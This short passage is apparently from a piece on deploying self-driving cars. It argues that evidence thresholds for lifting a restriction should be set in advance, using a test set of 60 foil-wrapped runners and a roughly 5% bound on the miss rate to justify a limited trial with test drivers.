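The company should decide in advance what evidence would end a restriction. For example, if the system detects all 60 foil-wrapped runners in an unused test set, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%. That may justify sending a few cars with test drivers to the next marathon, but not yet the whole fleet without test drivers.
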